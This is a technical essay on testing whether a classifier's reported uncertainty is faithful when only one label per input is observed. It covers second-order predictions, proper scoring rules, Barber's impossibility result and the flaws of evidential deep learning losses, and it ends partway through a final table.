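# Testing whether a learner's stated uncertainty is faithful when only labels are observed

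## What a learner reports about its uncertainty and what the labels record

A probabilistic classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an X-ray, and returns a probability for each label the input might have, such as "needs a cast" or "needs no cast". Engineers produce one by running a learning algorithm, called the learner, on labeled examples. Some learners also report how far off those probabilities might be. The study of such reports is called uncertainty quantification.

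The extra statement matters when somebody can act on it. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that gives a scan a 50% chance of needing a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, so that even a perfect reader would say 50%. Or the scan may show clearly whether a cast is needed, but the classifier cannot tell which diagnosis is right. A better classifier would help only in the second case, but the classifier reports 50% in both.

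### Three levels

Suppose a scan's observed label is 1, where 1 means "needs a cast" and 0 means "needs no cast". The true conditional distribution gives the actual probabilities of the possible labels for this scan. It might assign a probability of 0.7 to label 1, but nobody observes that number. The learner returns a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over the values that this probability might have. For this scan, the prediction might be a hump-shaped curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

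| Level | In the example | Does a true value exist? | Does the dataset hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of the label | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Distribution over that probability | Mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.15 | No | No |

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) list the same three levels but give no ground truth for the top one. Estimating a distribution requires samples from it, and there are none here because the probability for a given scan is one fixed number. A learner's uncertainty about that number depends on its prior knowledge and on how flexible a family of models it may fit. Given the same data, a learner with a more flexible family is more uncertain, even though the scan is the same.

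The middle level has a true value, but it is hard to estimate. A coin can be tossed a thousand times to estimate its probability of heads, but a typical dataset contains each scan only once, with one label. The learner therefore has to use evidence from similar scans and assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities.

### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the label itself, and it remains even when the true conditional distribution is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance of that distribution. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may give 50% for both, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. The paper also borrows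 the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure of an estimate of 20% because there is little data.

How much of a learner's uncertainty is irreducible can depend on its inputs, so the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, is only a first approximation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner measures one feature and separate cleanly once it measures a second. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make the same point with a die, which is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details of the throw. They add that in standard quantum mechanics radioactive decay stays random however rich the model. Because inputs can matter in this way, anyone judging a learner's reported uncertainty has to fix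 the inputs first.

Defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data can reduce also leaves out some ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the outcome depends on a hidden yes-or-no fact that the ordinary data never reveal. The uncertainty stays at log 2, the entropy of a fair coin, however much of that data arrives, but a single observation of a different kind brings it to zero. Defining epistemic uncertainty as ignorance includes this case. Under that definition, as *JUCAL* (2026) states it, a learner that knew the exact probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several labels stayed possible.

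### Mean and spread

A first-order prediction is one probability distribution over the labels. With two labels, it can be given as a single number θ, the probability of a 1. A second-order prediction is then a distribution over θ, usually a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1−θ)^(b−1), mean a/(a+b) and variance ab/((a+b)²(a+b+1)). The hump-shaped curve in the scan example is Beta(6, 4).

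Averaging a second-order prediction gives a first-order one, the mean prediction. The spread is how widely the second-order prediction is dispersed around that mean. Three very different states of knowledge can share a mean of 0.5:

| Report | Standard deviation | Central 95% range | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.289 | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.050 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.248 | 0.002 |
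| Point mass at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 only | 0.250 | 0 |

Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally credible. The point mass expresses complete certainty that the label is a fair coin toss. A user who sees only the mean prediction gets 0.5 each time. The last two columns use the law of total variance, as Haußmann and colleagues do, to split the variance of the label into an aleatoric part, the average of θ(1−θ), and an epistemic part, the variance of θ. The two parts add up to 0.25 in every row.

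Variance and entropy are two of several measures of spread, and they can disagree. A distribution spread evenly over the middle half of the scale, from 0.25 to 0.75, has the same entropy as one spread evenly over the two outer quarters, but the first has a variance of 0.021 and the second 0.146. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, find no consensus on which measure to use.

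The disagreement extends to what epistemic uncertainty means. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has ruled out all but two candidates, which make opposite predictions with certainty. This learner has the maximum epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but almost none if it means the number of candidates left. A report of "high epistemic uncertainty" is therefore not a definite claim unless it is clear which measure produced it.

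For more than two labels, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one positive parameter per class, and the mean probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all of them. Dirichlet(2, 1, 1) and Dirichlet(200, 100, 100) both have the mean (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but the standard deviation of the first class's probability is 0.22 for Dirichlet(2, 1, 1) and 0.025 for Dirichlet(200, 100, 100). Many papers treat the sum of the parameters, here 4 or 400, as a count of imaginary observations and interpret it as the learner's confidence.

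### Where the reports come from

Second-order reports usually come from one of four sources, and the source affects what the report can claim to be.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a distribution over possible models, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data under each model. Rescaling the product gives the posterior. Each model gives a probability for the new input, so the posterior over models becomes a distribution over that probability. The calculation is easy for a coin, where a Beta(1, 1) prior becomes a Beta(50, 50) posterior after 49 heads and 49 tails. For a neural network, as Jürgens and colleagues note, the exact calculation can be intractable, so practitioners use approximations.

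An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, for example with different random starting weights. Each network makes its own prediction, and together these predictions serve as a rough second-order prediction. If five networks predict the chance of a cast as 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, the mean prediction is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21.

Evidential deep learning trains one network to output the parameters of a second-order prediction by minimising a loss on labels. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, describe the result as a "meta distribution" over the predictive distribution. In the cast example, the network would output two numbers, a and b, where an ordinary classifier outputs one. This takes little compute because it needs only one network and no posterior over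 that network's weights.

A credal set is a set of first-order predictions, usually convex, with no weights attached to them. It is meant to contain the true conditional distribution. An ensemble yields such a set directly. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) considers sets made of all the weighted averages of a finite number of predictions, which for the five networks gives every probability from 0.2 to 0.8. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) starts from relative likelihood and keeps each candidate whose likelihood is at least some user-chosen fraction of the best candidate's. With 49 heads in 98 tosses and a fraction of 0.15, the surviving probabilities run from 0.40 to 0.60, much like the 95% range of Beta(50, 50). With one head in two tosses, they run from 0.04 to 0.96. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*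 (2026) reports no consensus on how to construct credal sets in a principled and scalable way.

### Scoring rules and calibration

Learners and human forecasters both need a penalty that makes the right probability the best one to report. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that weather forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the distribution it believes. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

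Squared error passes. Let the true probability of a 1 be θ and let the forecaster report p. The loss is (1−p)² if the label is 1 and p² if it is 0, so the expected loss is

θ(1−p)² + (1−θ)p² = (p−θ)² + θ(1−θ).

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when p equals θ and positive otherwise. For θ = 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.22 for 0.6, 0.25 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1. Expected absolute error, by contrast, is θ(1−p) + (1−θ)p. For θ = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster that knew the true probability was 0.7 would minimize its expected error by reporting 1.

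The same algebra holds if the forecaster's belief replaces the true probability. A forecaster that puts the chance at 0.6 expects the lowest loss from reporting 0.6, which is why Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe proper rules as encouraging honesty. Training relies on the version with the true probability, which is the report with the lowest average loss over enough data. Both versions concern first-order predictions, and Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) find no comparable loss that rewards a learner for honestly reporting the spread of its beliefs about the probability.

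Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and label frequencies across a group of inputs given the same prediction. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 scans a 50% probability that the patient needs a cast. If about 500 of those patients turn out to need one, the 50% is calibrated, up to sampling error. The 1,000 scans could all be ambiguous, or they could be 500 clear breaks and 500 clear non-breaks that the classifier cannot tell apart. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that ordinary calibration holds in both cases.

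### Two senses of "faithful"

In papers on this subject, a "faithful" report of uncertainty can mean an honest one or a valid one, and a report can be one without being the other. An honest report matches what the learner believes. A valid report gives ranges that contain the true probabilities at the stated rate, so about 95% of a learner's 95% ranges should contain the true probability.

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) drew a similar distinction for weather forecasting between consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, and quality, the match between forecasts and observations. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, checked 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments,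 which they describe as the typical situation.

A learner can report its uncertainty honestly and still give an invalid report. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts from the prior Beta(500, 500), which makes it nearly certain that every coin is close to fair. It then tosses each of a set of coins 100 times, and every coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. After 70 heads, its posterior is Beta(570, 530), and it accurately reports the posterior's 95% range of 0.49 to 0.55. This range misses the true value of 0.7. Even 100 heads in 100 tosses would raise the top of the range to only about 0.57, so the learner's 95% ranges never contain the truth. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) explains that Bayesian inference is not guaranteed to be valid when the prior disagrees with the process that generates the true values. The paper also distinguishes validity on average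 over that process from the stronger property of validity for each fixed true value. Anyone who claims "95%" should specify which of these they mean.

A report can also be valid but dishonest. For example, a learner might have a large batch of coins whose probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It starts from the matching prior, Beta(1, 1), and tosses each coin 98 times, so it ends up with a fairly narrow belief about each. For a coin with 49 heads, that belief is Beta(50, 50). But the learner reports Beta(1, 1) for every coin. The 95% range of that report runs from 0.025 to 0.975, and 95% of the coins fall inside it, as stated, even though the report conceals nearly everything the learner found out. Honest reports would also have been valid on average over the batch, and the range for a coin with 49 heads would have been about a fifth as wide.

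Credal sets have a cruder version of the same problem. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true label distribution. The set of all distributions is always valid by this definition, but it is useless to a doctor. A report of coverage should therefore also include the width of the sets.

Testing a machine's honesty also requires deciding what counts as its belief. For a Bayesian learner, the natural choice is the posterior, and an auditor who can calculate it can compare it with the report. An evidential network has no separate posterior to compare with its output, so Jürgens and colleagues argue that judging such methods requires a reference distribution. Testing validity doesn't require access to the learner's internal workings, but it does require the true probabilities or a way to do without them. A label can directly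 contradict a claim about labels, such as "this patient will not need a cast", but either label is compatible with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability of a cast.

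## What one label per input can and cannot reveal

To check a report of uncertainty against labels, an auditor must turn it into a claim that some set of labels could contradict. Either label fits "The classifier is fairly unsure about this scan," so the auditor could instead test "Half of the scans with this report need a cast." If that were true, it would be nearly impossible for 800 of 1,000 such scans to need a cast. No number of labels can favor one claim over another if both give every possible set of labels the same probability, as reports with the same mean do.

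### Reports with the same mean

Let Q be a second-order prediction for one scan, with density q(θ) over the probability θ that the scan's label is 1. A learner that believes Q finds the probability of a 1 by weighting each possible θ by its density:

P(label = 1) = ∫ θ q(θ) dθ = mean of Q.

The probability Q gives to a single label depends only on Q's mean. Beta(1, 1), Beta(50, 50) and a point mass at 0.5 therefore all give a label of 1 probability 0.5, despite their different spreads. The same holds for more than two classes, so Dirichlet(2, 1, 1) and Dirichlet(200, 100, 100) both give the three classes probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

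Adding more scans doesn't help. Suppose the scans are all different, each has one label, and each scan's θ is an independent draw from Q. The probability of a sequence of labels is then a product of terms that depend only on Q's mean. With ten scans and a mean of 0.5, every sequence has probability 1/1,024 under all three reports. A statistical test rejects a claim when certain sequences occur, so its chance of rejecting is also the same under all three. A test that rejects Beta(50, 50) 5% of the time when that report is right also rejects it only 5% of the time when θ follows Beta(1, 1).

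The variance of the labels adds no information beyond their mean, because a label with mean m has variance m(1−m) whatever the spread of Q. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that this variance measures only total uncertainty. It is still an upper limit on the variance of θ. If 1% of the scans with a given report need a cast, the standard deviation of θ among them is at most about 0.1. At a mean of 0.5, the limit on the variance is 0.25, which every distribution between 0 and 1 satisfies anyway.

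### Two populations of scans

In the X-ray example of Ahdritz and colleagues, the scans that get a 50% prediction may all be ambiguous, or they may be an equal mix of clear breaks and clear non-breaks. An auditor draws 1,000 of these scans at random and gets one label for each.

| | Ambiguous population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5 for every scan | 1 for half, 0 for half |
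| Chance that a random scan has label 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Casts among 1,000 scans | 500 on average, standard deviation 15.8 | 500 on average, standard deviation 15.8 |
| Correct second-order prediction | Point mass at 0.5 | Half the weight on 0, half on 1 |
| Average of θ(1−θ), the aleatoric part | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance of θ, the epistemic part | 0 | 0.25 |

In the mixed population, all the randomness comes from which scans the auditor draws. The labels look the same in both populations, although the correct reports are very different. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same contrast with two sets of pictures. One set contains only drawings that can be seen as either a vase or two faces, and the other mixes clear vases with clear faces. For preference data, where people choose the better of two options,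 *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) relies on repeated choices to identify the variance of the underlying preference.

The example assumes that nobody can sort the scans. Suppose instead that a radiologist notices a faint line on half of them, and that 90% of the scans with the line have label 1, compared with 10% of those without it. The average values of θ in the two groups are then about 0.9 and 0.1, so the variance of θ across all the scans is at least about 0.16. One label per scan is therefore enough to show that a report with a point mass at 0.5 is wrong.

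Johnson and colleagues note that the grouping loss, the error a predictor makes by treating different inputs alike, can be bounded from below but is difficult to bound from above. Finding the faint line proves that θ varies, but finding no such feature proves little, because an unexamined feature might still split the scans. Single labels can therefore show that a reported spread is too small if somebody finds the right feature, but they cannot show that it is large enough. They also cannot show that it is too large unless it exceeds the ceiling set by the mean.

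### What the argument takes for granted

The same-mean argument requires distinct inputs, one independent label for each, and no known link between their probabilities. If any of these conditions fails, an auditor may learn more. The auditor could collect a second independent label for the same scan, and in the mixed population the two labels would always agree. If the probabilities are known to be linked, the auditor could score predictions for several inputs jointly. For example, if 100 labels all come from one coin, 90 heads are unremarkable under Beta(1, 1) but nearly impossible under Beta(50, 50).

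Inputs can also repeat by chance, for example when each patient's record consists of a few categories. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how much repetition is enough. Their method starts from any guess at the probabilities. For each input that occurs at least twice, it squares the gap between the average label and the guess, then subtracts an estimate of the part due to label noise. The result is, on average, the squared error of the guess. The method ignores inputs that occur only once, because a single label gives no estimate of the noise.

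Whether ranges with guaranteed coverage can shrink depends on how M, roughly the number of input values that cover most of the population, compares with n², the square of the sample size. Lee and Barber show that the shortest such ranges scale as M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With 10,000 examples and a million equally likely inputs, this factor is about 0.3. The sample misses about 99% of the possible inputs, but around 50 pairs of examples share an input. With a trillion inputs, a shared input is very unlikely and the ranges cannot shrink.

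Another assumption is that the recorded label is a draw from the distribution the learner is trying to predict. Suppose a doctor marks "needs a cast" for 70% of the patients who need one and 20% of those who don't. If 60% of patients need one, the doctor marks 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50% of all patients, the same share as if half of them needed one and the doctor never erred. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that with one annotator of unknown reliability, the data generally do not determine calibration against the true label. Ahdritz and colleagues avoid the problem by defining θ as the share of doctors who would say that a scan requires a cast. This makes a doctor's mark a draw from the distribution being predicted, but the prediction is then about doctors' opinions.

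### Barber's impossibility result

Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that no procedure can turn even a large number of single labels into a narrow range for θ if the range's guarantee must hold for every distribution of the data.

A procedure receives n labeled examples drawn independently from one distribution, then a new input from the same distribution, and returns a range for the new input's θ. The range must contain θ with a probability of at least, say, 90%, whatever the distribution is. Statisticians call such a guarantee distribution-free. Barber requires 90% only on average over new inputs, which is weaker than requiring it at each input. The limit applies when no single input value has positive probability, so exact repeats never occur.

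Barber shows that under these conditions the range must also contain the new label at least 90% of the time. The label is 0 or 1, so a range can contain it only by reaching one end of the scale, which a range from 0.4 to 0.6 does not.

The proof enlarges the mixed population. It starts with a world in which θ is 0.5 for every input. A second world consists of a list of M inputs drawn from the first, with one fair coin toss per input fixing its θ permanently at 0 or 1. If M is much larger than n², data drawn from the list almost never include the same input twice. With 1,000 examples and a list of a billion, the chance of a repeat is at most about 0.1%. Without repeats, the data look exactly like data from the original world, so the procedure returns the same ranges. But the guarantee has to hold for the list too, where every θ is 0 or 1, so the ranges must contain these values 90% of the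 time.

Barber also calculates how long the ranges must be on average. If every input has the same θ, with θ no more than 0.5, and the range may miss with probability α below 0.5, the minimum is

1 − α/(2θ) when α is less than θ, and θ/(2α) otherwise.

For 90% ranges, the formula gives a minimum average width of 0.90 when θ is 0.5, 0.75 when θ is 0.2, and 0.05 when θ is 0.01. The formula does not include the sample size. At θ = 0.5, a procedure can reach the minimum by returning the whole scale nine times out of ten and an empty range otherwise, but these ranges are useless to a doctor.

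The theorem also limits auditors. Suppose a learner reports ranges of length 0.2, and an auditor uses single labels to decide whether to approve them. The auditor promises that, in every possible world, the chance of approving the ranges and then having one miss the next θ is at most 10%. If each rejected range is replaced with the whole scale, which has length 1, the combined procedure has Barber's guarantee. Its average length must therefore be at least 0.9 in a world where θ is always 0.5. If the auditor approves with probability p in that world, the average length is 0.2p + (1−p), so p is at most 0.125, even if all the learner's ranges contain θ.

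A learner can still estimate θ accurately, but single labels alone cannot guarantee that it has done so. Sets of labels can still have guaranteed coverage, because a new label can show whether such a set contains it. Johnson and colleagues show that the limit does not apply to paired labels.

### What smoothness buys

The usual way around this is to assume that θ changes slowly from one input to the next. The labels of nearby inputs then act like repeated tosses of almost the same coin. Suppose each scan has a fracture width in millimeters, and θ changes by at most 0.05 per millimeter. A learner estimates θ for a new scan from 400 earlier scans whose widths are within one millimeter of the new one, and half of them have label 1. Sampling error adds about 0.05 on either side, and the change in θ over that millimeter adds at most another 0.05, so the range is about 0.4 to 0.6.

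Smoothness helps less as the number of features grows. With a known limit on the slope and d features, the length of the ranges shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), according to standard results that Lee and Barber cite. For a million examples, this factor is 0.01 with one feature and about 0.32 with ten. Lee and Barber add that a procedure cannot match the best rate for a given level of smoothness unless it knows that level in advance.

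Labels can refute a particular slope limit if groups of neighboring scans have very different label frequencies, but they cannot confirm one. With one label per scan, a population in which θ jumps between 0 and 1 from one scan to the next, with no visible pattern, looks the same as a population with θ = 0.5 throughout. In the jumping population, the range of 0.4 to 0.6 would never contain θ.

Wrong assumptions of this kind can cause errors even with plenty of data. Johnson and colleagues trained several methods on a large artificial dataset with one numerical input and known probabilities, which varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. The methods included an ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier, which is a Bayesian method with a built-in assumption about smoothness. Both learned wrong probabilities near the middle of the input range and reported low uncertainty there. Nobody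 could have detected the error from those reports without knowing the true probabilities.

### Is it enough to pass every test?

Some computer scientists argue that a user doesn't need the true probabilities, provided the predictions pass every test an observer could carry out. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from events that happen once per patient, such as surviving five years after a cancer diagnosis. If each patient's record is unique, there is no group of identical patients whose survival rate could define the probability. Observed outcomes also can't show whether the true probabilities lie between 0 and 1 or each outcome is fixed in advance.

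They therefore set a different standard. A test receives a patient together with an outcome, which is either the real one or one simulated from the predicted probability, and it accepts or rejects the pair. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a given family of tests and a tolerance ε if every test A in the family satisfies

|P(A accepts a real pair) − P(A accepts a simulated pair)| ≤ ε.

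One test accepts a scan and its label when the scan has the faint line and the label is 1. Half the scans have the line, and 90% of those have label 1, so the test accepts 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of real pairs. If the classifier predicts 50% for every scan, the test accepts only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of simulated pairs, so the classifier fails at any tolerance below 0.2. A classifier that predicted 90% for scans with the line and 10% for scans without it would pass.

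The standard gets stricter as the auditor gets more access. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a prediction program. The board first sees only patients and outcomes, then also sees the program's predictions for those patients, then can query the program about any patient, and finally can read its code. For a board that sees the predictions, the standard is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many chosen subgroups as well as overall. A board that can query the program can run much stronger tests with the same computing power, so Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors should have at least that access.

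Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can pass every efficient test with an incorrect model. Their example is a mixed population in which no efficient method can separate the 0s from the 1s. Predicting 0.5 for everyone passes every efficient test, although each prediction is off by 0.5. More information about each person may later make it possible to tell the two groups apart.

In the statistics blog post *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty* (2024), Jessica Hullman grants that calibrated predictions are trustworthy in a restricted sense. Someone who acts only on the prediction can't do better than treating it as the true probability. But a Bayesian also wants a summary of what the learner does and doesn't know, which a single probability leaves out. Hullman concedes that nobody can check such a summary against a ground truth, but still values it for communicating beliefs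 and diagnosing model failures.

In the X-ray example, a doctor who has to decide about a cast now needs only the calibrated 50%, and any choice will be wrong half the time in either population. If the doctor can first pay for an expert reading, the spread also matters, because a reading that identifies clear breaks would remove all the errors in the mixed population and none in the ambiguous one. Outcome indistinguishability is a reasonable standard for the mean prediction, but it does not help this doctor decide whether to pay. Even if the auditor saw the reported spreads and grouped scans by them, one label per scan would still test only the mean within each group.

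### Matching claims to data

Single labels can refute a claim about a set of predictions only when the set is wrong on average. Suppose a learner gives the range 0.4 to 0.6 for every scan in a group and says that 95% of these ranges contain the true probability θ. If the claim is true, the average θ is at most 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.62, so it would be refuted if 80% of a large sample got casts. A rate of 50% would not refute it, even in the mixed population, where every range misses θ.

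Even knowing the true probabilities would not be enough to tell whether a learner's report is honest, because a learner can honestly report a mistaken belief. An auditor needs some access to what the learner believes.

| Claim | What one label per input can refute | Data or access needed for a fuller test |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is right on average | A mean that differs from the label frequency among inputs with the same report | One label for each of many inputs, drawn from the distribution the learner is predicting |
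| The spread has the right size | A spread that is too small, if a known feature separates inputs with different label frequencies | Two or more independent labels for each input |
| The set contains the truth | Sets that are wrong on average across a group | Many independent labels for the same input, or a justified assumption that links inputs |
| The report is honest | Nothing | The learner's belief, such as a posterior that the auditor can calculate |

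## Whether the training loss dictates the reported uncertainty

Training moves a network toward the report with the lowest average loss. In a simple case such as a coin toss, an auditor can calculate that report before looking at any test data and compare its spread with the spread the evidence justifies. If the lowest-loss report is as wide after a million tosses as after ten, its spread comes from the loss rather than the evidence.

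The losses to check are second-order losses, which take a second-order prediction Q and a single label and return a number.

### Averaging an ordinary loss

The simplest second-order loss averages a first-order loss over Q, as if the learner drew a probability at random from Q and paid the penalty for that draw. Take squared error and a coin with true probability θ of heads. If Q has mean m and variance v, averaging the expected squared error, (p−θ)² + θ(1−θ), over guesses p drawn from Q gives

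θ(1−θ) + (m−θ)² + v.

Any variance in Q adds to the loss. For a fair coin and Q = Beta(c, c), the expected loss is 1/4 + 1/(4(2c+1)), which is 0.333 for the flat Beta(1, 1), 0.2525 for Beta(50, 50) and 0.25 for a point mass at 0.5. The learner therefore lowers its expected loss by reporting certainty, whether or not it has any evidence that the coin is fair. In training, the observed fraction of heads replaces θ, so after a single toss of heads, the report that minimizes the loss is certainty that the coin always lands heads.

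The same happens with any convex first-order loss, because the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average loss of the individual predictions. Log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed label, is convex too.

### Adding a penalty for certainty

To prevent this collapse, designers of evidential methods add a penalty. They multiply a positive number λ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to the uniform distribution, which is zero when Q is flat and grows as Q narrows. For a narrow bell curve with variance v, the penalty is −(λ/2) log v plus a constant. If each of N tosses brings its own penalty, the part of the total loss that depends on v is

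N[v − (λ/2) log v],

which is lowest at v = λ/2. N multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on the answer. If the penalty applies only once to the whole data set, the total is Nv − (λ/2) log v, which is lowest at v = λ/(2N).

A Bayesian learner with a flat prior ends up with a variance of about θ(1−θ)/N, which depends on the coin as well as on N. The table compares standard deviations, with λ chosen so that both penalized losses match the Bayesian learner for a fair coin after 1,000 tosses.

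| Learner | θ = 0.5, N = 1,000 | θ = 0.05, N = 1,000 | θ = 0.5, N = 100,000 | θ = 0.05, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.0158 | 0.0069 | 0.0016 | 0.0007 |
| Squared error, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, penalty per example, λ = 0.0005 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| Squared error, one penalty per data set, λ = 0.5 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

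With a penalty per example, the learner reports as much uncertainty after 100,000 tosses as after 1,000. With a single penalty, the spread shrinks at the right rate, but the learner reports the same spread for both coins, which is 2.3 times too wide for the biased one.

Log loss fixes that second problem. With a single penalty and λ = 1, the best report after H heads in N tosses is Beta(1+H, 1+N−H), exactly the Bayesian posterior from a flat prior. Bengs and colleagues (2022) point to a more general result, that the posterior minimizes the log loss plus a divergence from the prior. So a loss can produce the right spread for a coin if the penalty applies once to all the tosses together.

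With a penalty per example, log loss gives Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1−f)/λ), where f is the fraction of heads. The learner reports the distribution that 1/λ tosses would justify, regardless of how many tosses it was trained on. For λ = 0.01, one toss that lands heads gives Beta(101, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.01. A million tosses, half of them heads, give Beta(51, 51), with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the reported uncertainty is five times as large despite the extra data. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) also lists uncertainty that grows with more data among the pathologies of evidential learning.

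Shen and colleagues prove that the problem extends to a wide class of published methods. Some designers derived their losses from approximate Bayesian inference and others from a chosen target distribution, but several of these losses are the same. For each input, the report that minimizes this shared loss does not depend on the sample size. With log loss and a flat prior, it is a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter for each class is 1 + p/λ, where p is the true probability of that class.

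One possible correction is to set λ to 1/N, so that the N small penalties add up to one. Bengs and colleagues consider a λ that falls with N, but object that something outside the learner would then control its uncertainty. The correction works for a coin with log loss, but it fails for a network because N counts all the scans, not just those that resemble the scan at hand. A very flexible network trained on a million scans would report its uncertainty as if it had a million observations of each one, even a rare fracture that appears ten times in the data.

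Bayesian learning over models avoids this by placing a single penalty on the network's weights. Evidence from one scan then counts toward another to the extent that the model treats them alike. Bengs and colleagues distinguish this prior over models from the prior in evidential losses, which applies to each prediction separately.

### What the 2022 theorems and simulation show

Bengs and colleagues turn these complaints into two conditions that a second-order loss should meet when a learner sees repeated tosses of one coin:

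- A1: the expected uncertainty of the lowest-loss report never rises as N grows, and falls at some point.
- A2: as N goes to infinity, the report converges to a point mass at the true probability.

The paper's Theorem 1 covers the averaged loss without a penalty. If the first-order loss is convex, the best report is a point mass for every N, so uncertainty never falls and A1 fails. Theorem 2 adds a penalty and shows that A2 fails when λ is above a certain threshold, because the best report stays spread out. Theorem 3 shows that A1 fails when λ is at or below another threshold, because the best report is again a point mass.

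For squared error, Theorem 3 only repeats the case without a penalty, because its threshold is zero. The threshold is the smallest possible ratio of the excess loss (the average loss minus the loss of the mean) to the entropy of Q. If Q puts half its weight on each of two probabilities a distance d apart, the excess is d²/4 and the entropy is log 2, so the ratio goes to zero as d shrinks.

In the coin calculation, squared error with a penalty per example leaves a variance of about λ/2 for every small positive λ, so A2 always fails. A1 can also fail, as it did in the log-loss example, where the report widened between the first toss and the millionth.

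Bengs and colleagues also ran a simulation with a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. For each combination of λ and N, they drew ten data sets, searched for the report with the lowest loss, based on squared error, and averaged its entropy. They measured entropy in bits after dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins, so a flat report has 9.97 bits and a point mass has 0. The formula in their text has a penalty per example, which would make the entropy nearly constant in N. The entropies they report for the fair coin follow a different pattern:

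| N/λ | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Prediction with one penalty per data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.53 | 6.43 | 6.53 | 6.53 |
| 10,000 | 4.87 | 4.94 | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| 100,000 | 3.44 | 3.22 | Not run | 3.21 |
| Prediction with a penalty per example, any N | 9.71 | 9.96 | 9.97 | |

Entries with the same N/λ agree, as they should if the variance is λ/(2N). The simulation therefore seems to have used one penalty per data set. Elsewhere in the results, the one clear exception is the entry for λ = 0.00001 and N = 10, where the prediction is about 1.5 bits but the reported value is 0.

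Bengs and colleagues observe that with a large λ, the report in the simulation is still far from a point mass at huge sample sizes, and they take this as agreement with their theory. But the entropy falls by about 1.66 bits each time N grows tenfold, which is the rate for a Bayesian posterior, so the uncertainty does vanish in the limit. The simulation does support two other complaints. At N = 10,000, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 makes the report roughly ten times as wide, although the evidence is the same. The fair and biased coins also get almost the same entropy (4.87 and 4.85 bits at N = 100,000 and λ = 10, for example), although a Bayesian learner would be less than half as unsure about the biased coin as about the fair one.

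| Claim about squared error | No penalty | Penalty per example | One penalty per data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner reports certainty at every N | True | False | False |
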